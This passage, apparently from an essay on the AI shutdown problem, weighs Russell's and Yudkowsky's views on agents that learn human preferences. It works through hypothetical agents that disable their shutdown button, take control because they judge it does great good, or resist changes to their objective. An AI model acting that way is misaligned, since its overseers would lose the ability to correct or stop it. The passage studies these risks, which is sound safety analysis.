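Russell also thinks Yudkowsky undervalues the progress made by having the agent search for people's preferences. Someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program that does, and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But an agent with a flawed rule wouldn't let people fix the flaw, and they would never need to stop one whose rule was perfect.

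They also disagree about how close anyone is to building such an agent. Today's leading systems learn by gradual adjustment, and nobody knows how to give them exactly this kind of uncertainty. Russell answers that future systems might combine this training with more explicit programming.

Astral Codex Ten seems right to suggest that the disagreement comes down to whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that nothing could correct. Russell reasonably says that the paperclip agent is wrong from the start. But people want a shutdown button partly in case they have made that kind of mistake, and the agent's uncertainty protects them only from mistakes that the agent considers possible.

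An agent that learns people's preferences well might still leave its shutdown button alone, because it would know that most people would strongly object to its disabling the button. In the manuscript example, disabling the button gains the agent only 0.2 over waiting. If the overseers' objection to losing control counted for more than that, the agent would leave the button alone while it read their letters. This protection doesn't depend on the agent remaining unsure. But an agent that thought it could do an enormous amount of good by taking control might conclude that the good outweighed the objection.

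### Whether this agent has a fixed objective

This agent has a fixed objective, which is to satisfy people's preferences, and is unsure only about what that requires. The original argument for resistance doesn't apply when the agent expects a shutdown to be well judged, because it doesn't expect such a shutdown to set its objective back. The argument applies again once the agent expects a shutdown to be a mistake.

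Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that an agent's uncertainty about its objective affects its behaviour only if the agent can learn more. Suppose it thinks people are equally likely to want useful facts or entertaining ones, and it can never learn which. It will then behave exactly like an agent with a single known objective, the average of the two.

The agent also has the usual reason to protect its higher-level objective. Suppose its designers have told it to infer people's preferences from what they do, and later decide that it should give more weight to what people say. It will judge this change by the preferences it currently infers from people's actions. It might accept the change, since trying to reprogram an agent is an action that shows what people want. But it will decide how much that action counts using the rule the designers are trying to replace.
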